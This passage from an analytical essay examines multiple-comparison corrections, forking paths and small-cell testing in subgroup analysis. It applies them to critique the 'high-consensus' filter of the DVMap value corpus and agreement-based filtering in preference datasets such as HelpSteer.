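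The Bonferroni correction remains valid however much the subgroups overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it is stricter than necessary when tests nearly duplicate each other, because it counts each one in full.

The guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg is more limited. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that it holds when the tests are positively dependent, meaning roughly that a low p-value in one makes low p-values in the others more likely. Nested groups, such as Black women and young Black women, tend to meet this condition. Groups that divide up the same sample may not, because if women's support for a view is above the overall average, men's must be below it. Hemerik reports that the procedure often still works in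 practice, especially with tests for differences in either direction.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that is valid under any dependence. It divides the 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten tests and 4.8 for 71. It finds only one result among the ten p-values above, the same as Bonferroni. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) develops a procedure that uses what the analyst knows about the dependence and always finds at least as many results as this version.

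Another solution is to randomly shuffle the profiles among respondents, measure how far each of the 71 groups differs from the rest in standard errors, and record the largest difference. After thousands of repetitions, a group counts as significant only if its difference in the real data exceeds 95% of these largest values. The shuffled data contain the same overlaps between groups as the real data, so near-duplicate tests barely raise the threshold. Hemerik presents this as the *maxT method*, which controls the familywise error rate.

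Findings from overlapping groups are partly the same finding, and none of these methods changes that. If young Black women really differ from everyone else, all seven groups that contain them may be significant. These seven results also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for unrelated groups. With 71 tests, the eighth-smallest p-value has to be below only 0.0056, compared with 0.0007 for the smallest. A list of eight findings might then consist of one real difference, counted seven times, and one false positive.

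### Why the most extreme group looks too extreme

Suppose a survey reaches 100 people in each of 30 groups, and exactly half of the population of every group holds some view. Each group's sample share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 30 shares lies about two standard errors above the true 50%, so the top group appears to have about 60% support and the bottom group about 40%. Each share is an unbiased estimate for its own group, and the error comes entirely from picking out the extremes.

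Splitting the sample into smaller groups makes the problem worse, mainly because it increases the standard error. If the analyst divides the same 3,000 people into 120 groups of 25, the standard error doubles and the top group averages about 76%. In 1,000 groups of three, about 125 would be unanimously in favour and another 125 unanimously against.

A correction for multiple testing changes which groups an analyst reports, but not the estimate for each group. A strict threshold can make the reported estimates more exaggerated. Suppose one of the 30 groups really has 60% support, ten points above the rest. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, its result is significant only if its sample share is at least about 16 points above 50%. When the result is significant, the estimated difference averages about 18 points, nearly twice the true one.

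Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, warn that moving from a whole sample to subgroups automatically makes large estimates more likely, even if there is no real effect. They call a large error of this kind a *Type M* (magnitude) error.

### Choosing groups after seeing the data

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both require a count of the tests, and that count is often too low because analysts include only the tests in the final table, not the others they tried. An analyst can form 20 age ranges, such as "under 35" or "45 to 64", from six age bands, and 254 groups from eight categories of religion by merging categories. The analyst may also merge answers, such as "worry a lot" and "worry a little", or switch from one measure of agreement to another.

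Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises even if the researcher runs only one analysis, as long as the data influenced the choice of analysis. In one of their examples, on political partisanship and mathematical skill, researchers might report an effect in men but not women, in women but not men, or a difference between the two. Michael Wiebe, an economics student quoted in Gelman (2018), *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, objected that this is just multiple testing, in which researchers run many regressions and report the significant ones.

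Searching many subgroups can produce a false finding even if the analyst runs only one test. An analyst might notice that young Buddhists in a survey seem to agree with each other, and test only that group. If older Catholics had seemed to agree instead, the analyst would have tested them. The chance of a false positive depends on every test the data could have prompted, and nobody has a list of those tests.

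Gelman and colleagues reconstruct the list of possible comparisons behind a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 2,000 people, 52% of the babies of parents rated "very attractive" were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. But the survey used a five-point scale for attractiveness, and the researcher could have split it elsewhere or used another wave of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. The eight-point gap was also far too large to be credible, since known differences in sex ratios are typically less than one percentage point.

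Researchers can guard against false findings by choosing the groups, questions and measure before looking at the answers. They can also explore fewer subgroups. In their work on *GRASP*, a framework for measuring agreement within groups of raters, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) limited their exploration of combined attributes to reduce the risk of *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

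Hemerik describes a more flexible option that lets analysts select any subset of the tests after seeing the results. For every possible subset, it gives a minimum number of real effects, and with 95% probability all of these minimums are correct at once. In an example with 4,088 tests on riboflavin production, the minimum was 90 for the 100 tests with the smallest p-values. The guarantee covers only tests on the original list, so it would not cover an age range invented afterwards.

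### Cells too small to test

All of these corrections start from p-values, and a very small cell cannot produce a low one. Suppose an analyst wants to show that more than 60% of the people with a certain profile hold a view, and all three respondents in the cell hold it. If the true share were exactly 60%, this would happen with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Unanimity is the strongest result three people can give, so the cell can never reach 0.05, even without a correction. Six unanimous people would just reach it, at 0.047. With a Bonferroni correction for 71 tests, it would take 15. With only one respondent, the lowest possible p-value is 0.6.

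Tests on very small cells therefore produce hardly any false positives. The earlier figure of 3.6 applies only to groups large enough to reach the threshold. False consensus enters a dataset when developers skip the test and treat the observed agreement as real.

We also can't conclude that an untestable cell is divided. Hemerik stresses that failing to reject a null hypothesis is no reason to believe it. A cell of three will fail the test whether the profile it comes from has a complete consensus or is divided.

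Cells too small to test also make corrections stricter for the others, because each one adds to the number of tests. Analysts can avoid this by setting a minimum cell size before they look at the answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out combinations of age and ethnicity in a pool of 104 chatbot safety raters because some were too small to assess, including two with only two people each.

Many small cells can still provide evidence collectively. If support were 60% in every profile, about 22 out of 100 cells of three would unanimously hold the view, and 40 or more would do so by chance less than one time in 10,000. So if 40 cells are unanimous, support is almost certainly above 60% in at least some of those profiles. Hemerik calls a test of all the null hypotheses together a *global test*. It can show that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

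### The case for and against correcting

A developer who believes in a false consensus may train a model to attribute a view to people who don't hold it. Missing a real consensus can also do harm, because it may leave a minority's view hidden by the majority's, which is the problem that led researchers to split their data into subgroups.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it more likely that a true difference will be missed. In the example with 30 groups of 100, an uncorrected test has about a 52% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points in a group. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 13%. Prabhakaran and colleagues find no widely accepted practice for correction. Some researchers avoid p-values in exploratory work or insist on strict corrections, while others think such rules cause important discoveries to be missed. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results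 both without correction and after Benjamini–Hochberg, so readers can see how much the findings depend on correction.

According to Benjamini and Hochberg, strict control makes sense when a single false finding would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to the claim that a divided country contains at least one profile with a consensus, if that claim rests on one cell. When researchers make a separate decision for each of many subgroups, a small share of errors may be acceptable, and Benjamini and Hochberg list this as a natural use of their method.

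Gelman and colleagues reject the choice between these corrections. They argue that differences between social groups are almost never exactly zero, so the errors to guard against are badly misjudging a difference's size or getting its direction wrong, rather than falsely rejecting "no difference". They recommend a *multilevel model*, which estimates all the groups together and pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall pattern. Gelman (2017) also recommends this over picking out a few comparisons and adjusting their p-values.

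Their 1,000 simulations of eight schools, with small true differences in the effect of coaching on test scores, support this. Estimating each school's effect separately, without correcting for multiple comparisons, produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The multilevel model produced at least one significant difference in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction.

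The model is sometimes less cautious than a correction. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, where real differences were large, the model supported more confident claims than a false discovery rate correction did. It adapts to how much the groups differ, whereas Bonferroni uses the same threshold whether the differences are large or small.

This argument is strong for comparisons between groups, but part of it doesn't apply to claims of consensus. The hypothesis that two groups are exactly alike is nearly always false, but the hypothesis that no more than 60% of a group holds a view is true of many real groups, so false positives are a real concern when testing for consensus. The case for estimating groups together still applies because it doesn't depend on which hypothesis the analyst tests.

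The argument for this approach in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) also assumes that the model of the data and the prior distribution, which describes how much groups are likely to differ, are both correct. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that crossed attributes are harder to model. With two sexes, four racial groups, three treatments and five outcomes, they would not treat the 120 combinations as interchangeable, and they say that such cases need more research. Profiles in value datasets have this same crossed structure. A multilevel model also doesn't remove the problem of forking paths if the analyst chooses the question or the categories after seeing the data. *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (2014) notes that Gelman, who had written that people usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons, was by then spending a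 lot of time worrying about them.

### Confirmation on held-out respondents

The most direct check on a search is to test its results on people who weren't part of it. An analyst randomly divides the respondents in two and searches the first half freely. The analyst then writes down a few specific claims and tests only those on the second half, the *held-out* respondents. The number of comparisons in the search, including uncounted ones, no longer matters. If the analyst tests three groups on the held-out half, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017, instead of 0.0007 for all 71.

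Measuring support again with fresh respondents also corrects the inflated estimate for the top group. In the example with 30 evenly divided groups of 100, each half of the data contains 50 people per group. The top group in the first half would show about 64% support on average, but the same group would average 50%, its true level, in the second half.

Benjamini and Hochberg describe a similar sequence in drug development, where researchers screen many chemicals and then retest the promising ones in a confirmatory phase. They suggest controlling the false discovery rate during screening, because too many false leads would burden that phase.

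The data must be split by respondent, so that all of one person's answers fall in the same half. Otherwise, an unusual person who made a group stand out during the search could also help confirm the result. The held-out half can be used only once, because if a claim fails and the analyst goes back to choose another group, that half has become part of the search. Both halves also share any faults in recruitment, so a panel that reaches mostly city dwellers can confirm a pattern that doesn't hold in the countryside.

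Splitting a sample into one half for searching and one for confirmation reduces statistical power for large groups and leaves too few people to confirm findings in the smallest. If a group's only member falls in the first half, nobody is left in the second, and a group of three leaves at most two. For these small groups, researchers have to recruit new respondents. Suppose a search suggests three groups, each with a true difference of ten points. With 300 new people per group and a significance threshold of 0.017, each test would detect the difference about 86% of the time. This would take 900 new respondents, compared with 9,000 to recruit 300 for each of the 30 groups.

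## A value corpus built from the World Values Survey

DVMap, which Zhu and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is the clearest published case of treating observed agreement as consensus. It trains language models to answer value questions as a person with a detailed demographic profile would. Its training corpus includes a profile's answer to a question only if every respondent with that profile gave the same answer. Zhu and colleagues call this data "high-consensus", but their own figures suggest that most of it comes from profiles with only one respondent.

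### Profiles, questions and the filter

Each DVMap profile combines 11 attributes from wave 7 of the World Values Survey: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income, occupation, sector of employment, education, religion and language. Zhu and colleagues reduce income from ten steps to three, group age into five bands, and replace the number of children with a yes or no.

Even without religion and language, the attributes allow 77,760 profiles in each country (2 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 9 × 8 × 3 × 3). National samples are far smaller. *ACE-Align* lists between 1,200 and 2,609 usable respondents for the seven DVMap countries it also covers. Many of the profiles are rare or absurd, and real people are concentrated in the common ones, but most respondents will still have a profile that no one else in their national sample shares.

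For each profile and question, Zhu and colleagues compute the Shannon entropy, H, of the answers and discard the cell if H is above zero, which happens as soon as two respondents disagree. Large cells are therefore more likely to be discarded than small ones. A cell in which 49 of 50 people agree fails, although it is excellent evidence of consensus, while a cell with one respondent always passes. Pairs and trios from divided populations will also pass fairly often by chance.

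The corpus covers ten countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Zhu and colleagues chose them to span the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by how traditional or secular their values are and how much weight they give to survival or self-expression. The 16 questions ask about matters such as the importance of religion, confidence in the police and whether men make better political leaders. Twelve have four possible answers and one has five. The other three use ten-point scales, which Zhu and colleagues reduce to low, medium and high. This grouping creates some agreement, because two people who chose different numbers may now be counted as giving the same answer.

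After filtering, the corpus contains 56,152 samples, each pairing a profile and a question with an answer.

### How many labels rest on one person

Zhu and colleagues don't report cell sizes, but about 32.8% of the samples share a profile with another sample. The remaining 67.2% must therefore be singletons, which pass the filter by construction.

The other figure is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues write that they filtered out about 9.2% of divergent samples, but they don't say what total this percentage is based on. The table shows three possible readings.

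| What the 9.2% is a share of | Share of shared-profile data that survives | Singletons among what remains |
|---|---|---|
| All samples, one per respondent and question | 72% | 74% |
| Only the samples that share a profile | 91% | 69% |
| All cells, if every shared profile has two people | 53% | 89% |

In the third reading, a sample is a cell, since the filter discards whole cells. Out of 100 respondents, 67 would be singletons and the other 33 would form about 16 pairs, making about 84 cells. Removing 9.2% of the cells takes out nearly eight pairs and leaves 76 cells, 67 of them singletons. The singletons' share is higher if some shared profiles have three or more people.

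The middle column gives some reason to prefer the third reading. Data from a shared profile is kept only if everyone with that profile agreed. The first two readings therefore imply that two people with the same profile would give the same answer at least 72% or 91% of the time, depending on the reading, on questions with three to five options.

That would be remarkably high. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the same survey wave. Using 35 attributes per person and 95% of the data, the forests correctly predicted 74.9% of answers to yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would be right half the time. The third reading requires agreement of only 53%. This argument rests on plausibility and can't replace a count of respondents per cell, which should be easy once Zhu and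 colleagues publish their corpus and code, as they promise to do.

The DVMap corpus is also smaller than the filter can explain. It has 56,152 answers, about as many as 3,500 people would give to 16 questions. By *ACE-Align*'s count, seven of the ten countries alone have 12,788 usable respondents, who could give about 205,000 answers. Zhu and colleagues must therefore have left out many respondents for some other reason. The percentages in the table apply to the final corpus only if this further exclusion removed singletons and shared profiles at similar rates.

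Researchers who need many respondents in each cell have to use much coarser profiles than DVMap's, which fix 11 attributes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared simulated people with real ones from the survey's US sample of 2,594 and kept only cells with at least 100 respondents. There are 24,310 ways to choose eight of their 17 attributes, and across all of those choices only 59 cells were large enough.

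### Training and test results

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them with *Group Relative Policy Optimization*. (The "group" is a batch of the model's answers, not a demographic group.) The model reads a profile and a question, reasons about how the two relate, and produces eight answers. Each answer earns a reward of one if it matches the label and zero if it doesn't, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely.

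The main test has 6,240 samples from profiles that do not appear in the training data. The tuned model with eight billion parameters answered 48.6% correctly, compared with 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2, a much larger open-weight model, and 48.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither DeepSeek-v3.2 nor GPT-4o was trained on the corpus.

If all 6,240 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on 48.6% would be about 1.2 percentage points. They aren't independent, because each profile contributes several answers, and a model that misjudges how religious someone is may get several of that person's answers wrong. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of test profiles, but 6,240 is 10 × 16 × 39, which would fit 39 profiles from each of the 10 countries with answers to all 16 questions, or 390 profiles in total.

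With 16 answers per profile, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + 15ρ, where ρ is the correlation in correctness between two answers from the same profile. A correlation of 0.05 would widen the margin of error to 1.6 points, and 0.2 would widen it to 2.5. The lead over GPT-4o is only six answers, but the lead over DeepSeek is probably real, since errors that two models share on the same questions cancel out when the models are compared.

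Zhu and colleagues tested the filter in a smaller experiment with the four-billion-parameter model. The untrained model scored 44.3%. Training with the strict filter raised the score to 47.9%. Training with a looser filter, which also kept cells with some disagreement and used the majority answer as the label, raised it to 46.5%. They conclude that high-entropy cells add noise and that excluding them gives the model more precise labels.

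The 1.4-point difference is about 87 test answers. If exactly one of the two versions was right on 20% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.1 points without clustering and 1.5 with a correlation of 0.05. The result is therefore borderline, even before allowing for small score differences between training runs of the same model. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

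Even if the improvement is real, it is not evidence that the remaining labels reflect a consensus. Both versions contain the same singletons, so comparing the versions doesn't test those labels. When two people with the same profile disagree, neither answer has a majority, so the looser version must either drop the cell or pick an answer arbitrarily. The experiment mostly shows that a model does slightly better without labels that are known to be in dispute. A more informative experiment would compare a model trained only on unanimous cells with several respondents to one trained on the same number of singletons.

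Zhu and colleagues split the corpus into training and test profiles after filtering it, so neither part contains two people who share a profile and disagree. This may give the strict version an advantage, because its training labels went through the same selection as the test labels.

The advantage may be small. If the test really consists of 390 profiles with all 16 answers intact, nearly all of them must be singletons. Even if two people with the same profile matched on each question 80% of the time, they would match on all 16 only about 3% of the time, assuming the questions are independent. A test of singletons is close to an ordinary sample of individuals with unusual profiles, and the filter would hardly have changed it.

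### Low accuracy and consensus

A model trained on these labels is wrong more than half the time, but that alone doesn't disprove that the labels represent a consensus. If every profile were unanimous but the answer varied between profiles with no pattern, no model could predict the answers of an unseen profile.

A model that knows only a person's profile can't be right more often, on average, than the share of people with that profile who give the most common answer. So if the test labels are individual answers, the model's accuracy sets a lower limit of about 48.6% on the average share, but the true average could be 50% or 95%.

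Other evidence points towards the low end of that range. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) uses age, gender, education, income and left–right position to predict answers to 42 items in the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers is 0.21, so the five attributes explain about 4% of the variation. For the most predictable item, how people feel about their household income, the correlation is 0.47, or 22% of the variation. Eleven attributes would explain more than five, and a linear model misses some effects of particular combinations, but those effects would have to be enormous to produce consensus when the associations are this weak.

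DVMap's results also fit a weak link between profiles and values. Across questions, the correlation between accuracy and the entropy of the answers is −0.857, so the model does well where most people agree and badly where they are divided. A rule that ignored the profile and always gave the most popular answer would show the same pattern. Tuned models of different sizes and families also reach similar accuracy. Tuning raised Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.2% to 49.0%, slightly above the tuned eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. We would expect this if the profile attributes limited accuracy to around 50%, although the models might share some other weakness.

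The obvious check is to compare DVMap with a rule that always gives each country's most popular answer, but Zhu and colleagues compare it only with other language models, which may be easy to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four untuned models on 16 questions from the same survey wave, a different set from DVMap's. It compared the models with simple predictors built from real answers, including a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. Every model was 11 to 22 points less accurate than the best predictor. DVMap might therefore match GPT-4o and still be less accurate than a lookup table.

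Two of DVMap's additional tests leave the same doubt. In one, Zhu and colleagues switched each profile's income from low to high or the reverse, in 5,446 pairs of samples. The tuned model changed its answers to non-financial questions less often than the untuned one. They interpret this as a sign that it weighs the whole profile, but a model that had learned to give everyone the popular answer would also rarely change it. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the model's changes with the differences between real people on high and low incomes.

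The other test used seven questions that were not in the training data. Accuracy on confidence in the courts rose by 13 points, presumably because the training data included confidence in the police. Accuracy on trust in strangers fell by six points, although the training data included a very similar question about trust in people the respondent knows personally. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the high levels of trust in familiar people, and it apparently carried that answer over to strangers.

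The results on new countries are more favourable to DVMap. The tuned Llama model scored 48.4% in eight countries that were not in its training data, including Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam, up from 36.9%. Some of what it learned about how people answer these questions clearly holds beyond the original ten countries. Without a majority-answer baseline, we can't tell how much of that depends on the profiles.

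### What a model can learn from single respondents

Singletons can still be useful training data. Each is a real person's answer, and statisticians routinely fit models to data in which no two people share every attribute. These models work by learning from similar people.

Suppose the corpus contains 100 people whose profiles differ only slightly, and 60 of them say politics is "not very important" while 40 say "rather important". Each person is a singleton with an entropy of zero. A model that always gives the first answer gets an average reward of 0.60, and one that always gives the second gets 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model towards the first answer, the most common one among these people, even though no label shows consensus.

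Sinacola and colleagues provide evidence that this works. They trained random forests on individual respondents without filtering for agreement. With 1% of the data, or about 940 people, the forests predicted yes-or-no answers correctly 71.6% of the time, slightly better than the best language models in the comparison. Training on 95 times as many people raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, so a modest number of individuals was enough to learn most of what could be predicted from these attributes.

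So DVMap's training may well be sound even though "consensus" is the wrong word for its labels, but the word affects how a developer will interpret the model's mistakes. If the 100 labels are individual answers, a model that is right 60% of the time may be doing as well as anyone can, because the other 40% reflects disagreement between similar people. A developer who takes each label to be the settled view of a demographic group would instead see that 40% as errors that better training could remove.

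The reward also favors answers that hide the disagreement. A model that reproduced the split, giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, would earn 0.52 on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gave the popular answer would earn 0.6. The trained model would therefore tend to give the same answer for all 100 profiles, making a 60–40 split look unanimous. This need not distort the overall totals across many different profiles, and the filtered four-billion-parameter model came closer to the survey's overall distribution of answers than the untrained one.

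Language models already tend to make this error without such training. Chen and colleagues found that the models consistently exaggerate how much a person's group determines their answers. In the United States, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. In up to 41% of the cases examined on value questions from around the world, the models' answers showed a split between groups that does not exist among real people. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, so DVMap may do better or worse, but labels that present each profile as unanimous are unlikely to help.

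Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles, which are based on each group's most common answer, capture social roles rather than individuals with their own personalities and experiences. But when a group has only one member, its most common answer is that person's answer, which reflects their personality and experiences as well as the 11 attributes.

Those personal differences seem to provide most of the predictive information. *ExpertIVS* (2026) gives a language model a written account of a person's values and asks it to predict the person's other answers. Removing the demographic attributes lowers the model's accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. Developers should therefore ask people about their values to predict their individual answers, and include more than one person from any group they want to represent.

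### Two datasets that keep the disagreement

*WORLDVALUESBENCH*, which uses the same survey wave, includes a small probe set for comparing models with groups of people. Zhao and colleagues define these groups by continent, urban or rural residence and four levels of education. Of the 48 combinations, 46 had more than five participants. For each of 36 questions, they drew five answers at random from each of those 46 groups, 8,280 in total, and discarded none because of disagreement.

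Five answers are too few to describe a group, so Zhao and colleagues instead pool answers across groups. For urban residents, for example, they combine all 24 urban groups, which gives 120 answers per question. They then measure the *Wasserstein distance* between the human and model distributions, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A model that gives everyone the popular answer scores poorly on a divided question. Two of the four models they tested, both with seven billion parameters, did worse than a baseline that spread its answers evenly over the options.

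Every group contributes five answers to the pool whatever its size, so Oceania supplies a sixth of the urban answers. The pooled distribution is less noisy than any single group's, but it doesn't represent the world's urban population.

*ACE-Align* examines how a profile's level of detail affects results. Each profile consists of a country and one to four binary attributes (gender, education, residence and marital status). Using all four divides a country into 16 cells, which average 162 people in the US sample of 2,596. With eleven attributes, most of those people would be the only person in their cell.

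The method trains a model on differences between cells. It might compare married, college-educated German women in rural areas with those in cities, measure how the distribution of answers shifts, and train the model to shift its own answers by the same amount. It skips a comparison if either cell has fewer than ten respondents. This threshold is low. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the difference between two cells of ten has a standard error of 22 percentage points. But a model that learns from thousands of comparisons can average out much of this noise, and the threshold prevents a single respondent from being treated as a unanimous group.

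*ACE-Align* scores models out of 100, based on the Wasserstein distance between their answers and the survey's. It reports an average of 85.87 for profiles with one attribute and 85.42 for profiles with four, compared with 81.25 and 80.60 for the untrained model. This improvement is statistically significant after correction for 36 comparisons, but the advantage of 1.4 to 1.6 points over the strongest competing method is not.

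Scores fall slightly as profiles become more detailed, perhaps partly because of small cells. The survey's distribution for a small cell is a noisy estimate, so even a model that predicted the true distribution would not match it exactly. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, such a model would lose about two points in a cell of 500 people and five in a cell of 62. Small cells therefore lower a model's score here, although they make the data look better under DVMap's filter.

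In an experiment close to DVMap's approach, *ACE-Align* trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters only on the most popular answer in each cell, without the differences between cells. This training lowered the model's average score from 81.25 to 80.30 for profiles with one attribute and from 80.60 to 79.33 for profiles with four. The same training raised the score of a Qwen model of the same size by 1.2 points for profiles with one attribute and made almost no difference for profiles with four. Teaching a model each group's most popular answer doesn't reliably teach it how the group's answers are distributed, even when every group has at least ten people.

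## What happens when data are filtered by agreement

DVMap discards any cell in which two respondents disagree. Developers of preference and safety datasets often filter raters' judgments similarly, even when every item has several raters. Their three main methods all remove real differences of opinion along with mistakes.

*Dropping items* means discarding every item on which the raters disagree too much. The aim is to remove vague questions and items that are too hard to judge, but this also removes clear questions on which people hold different views. Meta filtered data this way to teach its chatbots when to send a picture. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the project, says that Meta kept only "high-consensus" data because the task is inherently subjective.

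*Dropping raters* means removing all ratings from people who often disagree with the others. This is meant to exclude careless or dishonest raters, but people with unusual views also disagree often.

*Dropping ratings* means keeping only the most similar ratings of each item, such as the closest three out of five. This removes mistakes caused by inattention, but it also removes the minority's answer when a few raters disagree with the rest.

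### Three unanimous raters and a fourth

Suppose a developer has people judge thousands of chatbot responses as offensive or not. Across responses, the share of people who would say "offensive" follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, so shares near 50% are the most common and shares near 0% or 100% are rare. Three randomly chosen raters judge each response, and the developer keeps the responses on which all three agree.

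If a share p of raters would call an item "offensive", all three raters do so with probability p³. The average of p³ over this distribution is 0.2, and three votes for "not offensive" are equally likely, so 40% of items are unanimous. The average of p⁴ is 1/7, so when all three raters say "offensive", a fourth agrees with probability (1/7)/0.2 = 5/7, or 71%.

This drop from 100% to 71% is *regression to the mean*. Some items pass the filter because most people agree about them, and others because the three raters happened to be like-minded. The fourth rater is drawn separately, and is more likely to disagree on the second kind of item.

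The drop is steeper with fewer raters. A Beta(2,2) distribution has the same effect as four earlier votes, two on each side, which outweigh one or two real votes but not ten. Three unanimous votes bring the total to five out of seven, and n unanimous votes bring it to (n + 2)/(n + 4).

| Raters per item | Items that are unanimous | Next rater agrees with them | Two new raters agree with each other |
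|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| 3 | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 21% | 78% | 69% |
| 10 | 8% | 86% | 77% |

The last column shows the true pairwise agreement on the items that pass. Filtering with three raters raises it only from 60% to 64%, while observed agreement rises from 60% to 100%. On 11% of the items that pass, most people would disagree with the three raters.

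These figures depend on how opinion varies between items. If people were evenly split on every item, three raters would still all agree on a quarter of the items, and a fourth rater would agree with them on only half of those. If everyone agreed on every item, the fourth rater would always agree. The three raters' agreement on the items kept is 100% in both cases, so it can't be evidence of consensus. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because alpha would also be 1 in both cases as long as both answers occur among those items.

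### The closest three ratings out of five

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, which developers use to train reward models, show how much filtering can raise reported agreement. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), at least three people rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. If the three ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. The company that supplied the raters also removed people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still had a gap of more than two points. Together, these steps excluded about half of all annotations.

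In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked raters to compare two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three most similar ratings for each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons in which even these were more than two points apart. They also left out the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

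Both papers measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. The version they use counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Dataset | Before filtering | After the first steps | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |

Part of the rise in the first row may be a real improvement, because Wang, Dong and colleagues also clarified the instructions during data collection. But the rise in the second row comes entirely from selection, since all three figures describe the same set of ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues correctly conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but they also take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, which doesn't follow.

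The filter would find agreement even if people answered at random, because five yes-or-no votes always include at least three that match, and the filter keeps the closest three. On the preference scale, any five ratings include at least three on the same side of zero, and ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart. A comparison with five valid ratings therefore can't fail the test for excessive disagreement. For example, the filter reduces ratings of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2 to three 2s, although two of the five people thought the other response was much better.

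*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to over 40,000 comparisons and reported a final kappa of 0.890, which it attributes to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed items. Specialist raters may well agree more than others, but because the kappa was computed after these removals, we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the raters and how much from the filtering.

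### What the discarded ratings contain

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), who include several of HelpSteer2's developers, restored the ratings that the filter had removed. This raised the number of comparisons from 10,000 to about 12,000, and raters preferred different responses in 24% of the full set. Kappa was 0.389, which isn't directly comparable with the final 0.791 because it was calculated on the differences between two responses' scores rather than on the scores themselves. In MultiPref, a second dataset with four raters per comparison, preferences diverged in 39% of cases.

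Most of the disagreement was about taste. Response length was a cause in 44% of the divided HelpSteer2 comparisons, formatting in 32%, aesthetic taste in 22%, and an ambiguous prompt in 22%. These percentages overlap because a comparison can have several causes, and they are approximate because the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. In one MultiPref comparison, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53.

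Errors in the chatbots' responses played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that divided raters. These errors can be hard to detect, so some raters may miss them. If only one rater out of three or more spots a false statement, a filter that keeps the most similar ratings may discard that person's rating.

Restoring the discarded ratings doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on all the annotations and found that the models still favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards instead of a single score were better at distinguishing these cases.

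### Removing raters who disagree

Suppose a fifth of raters hold the opposite view from the rest on every item. Each of them agrees with about 20% of the pool, while everyone else agrees with about 80%. If a developer removes the fifth of raters with the lowest agreement, this removes the whole minority and leaves a unanimous pool. A real minority would differ on fewer items, but its members would still tend to rank lower on agreement than equally careful members of the majority.

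*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests such filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, people who answer without trying. One contains ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other is a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experience of the job. The paper ranks people by their average agreement with others, and by two more elaborate scores, MACE and CrowdTruth, then removes those at the bottom.

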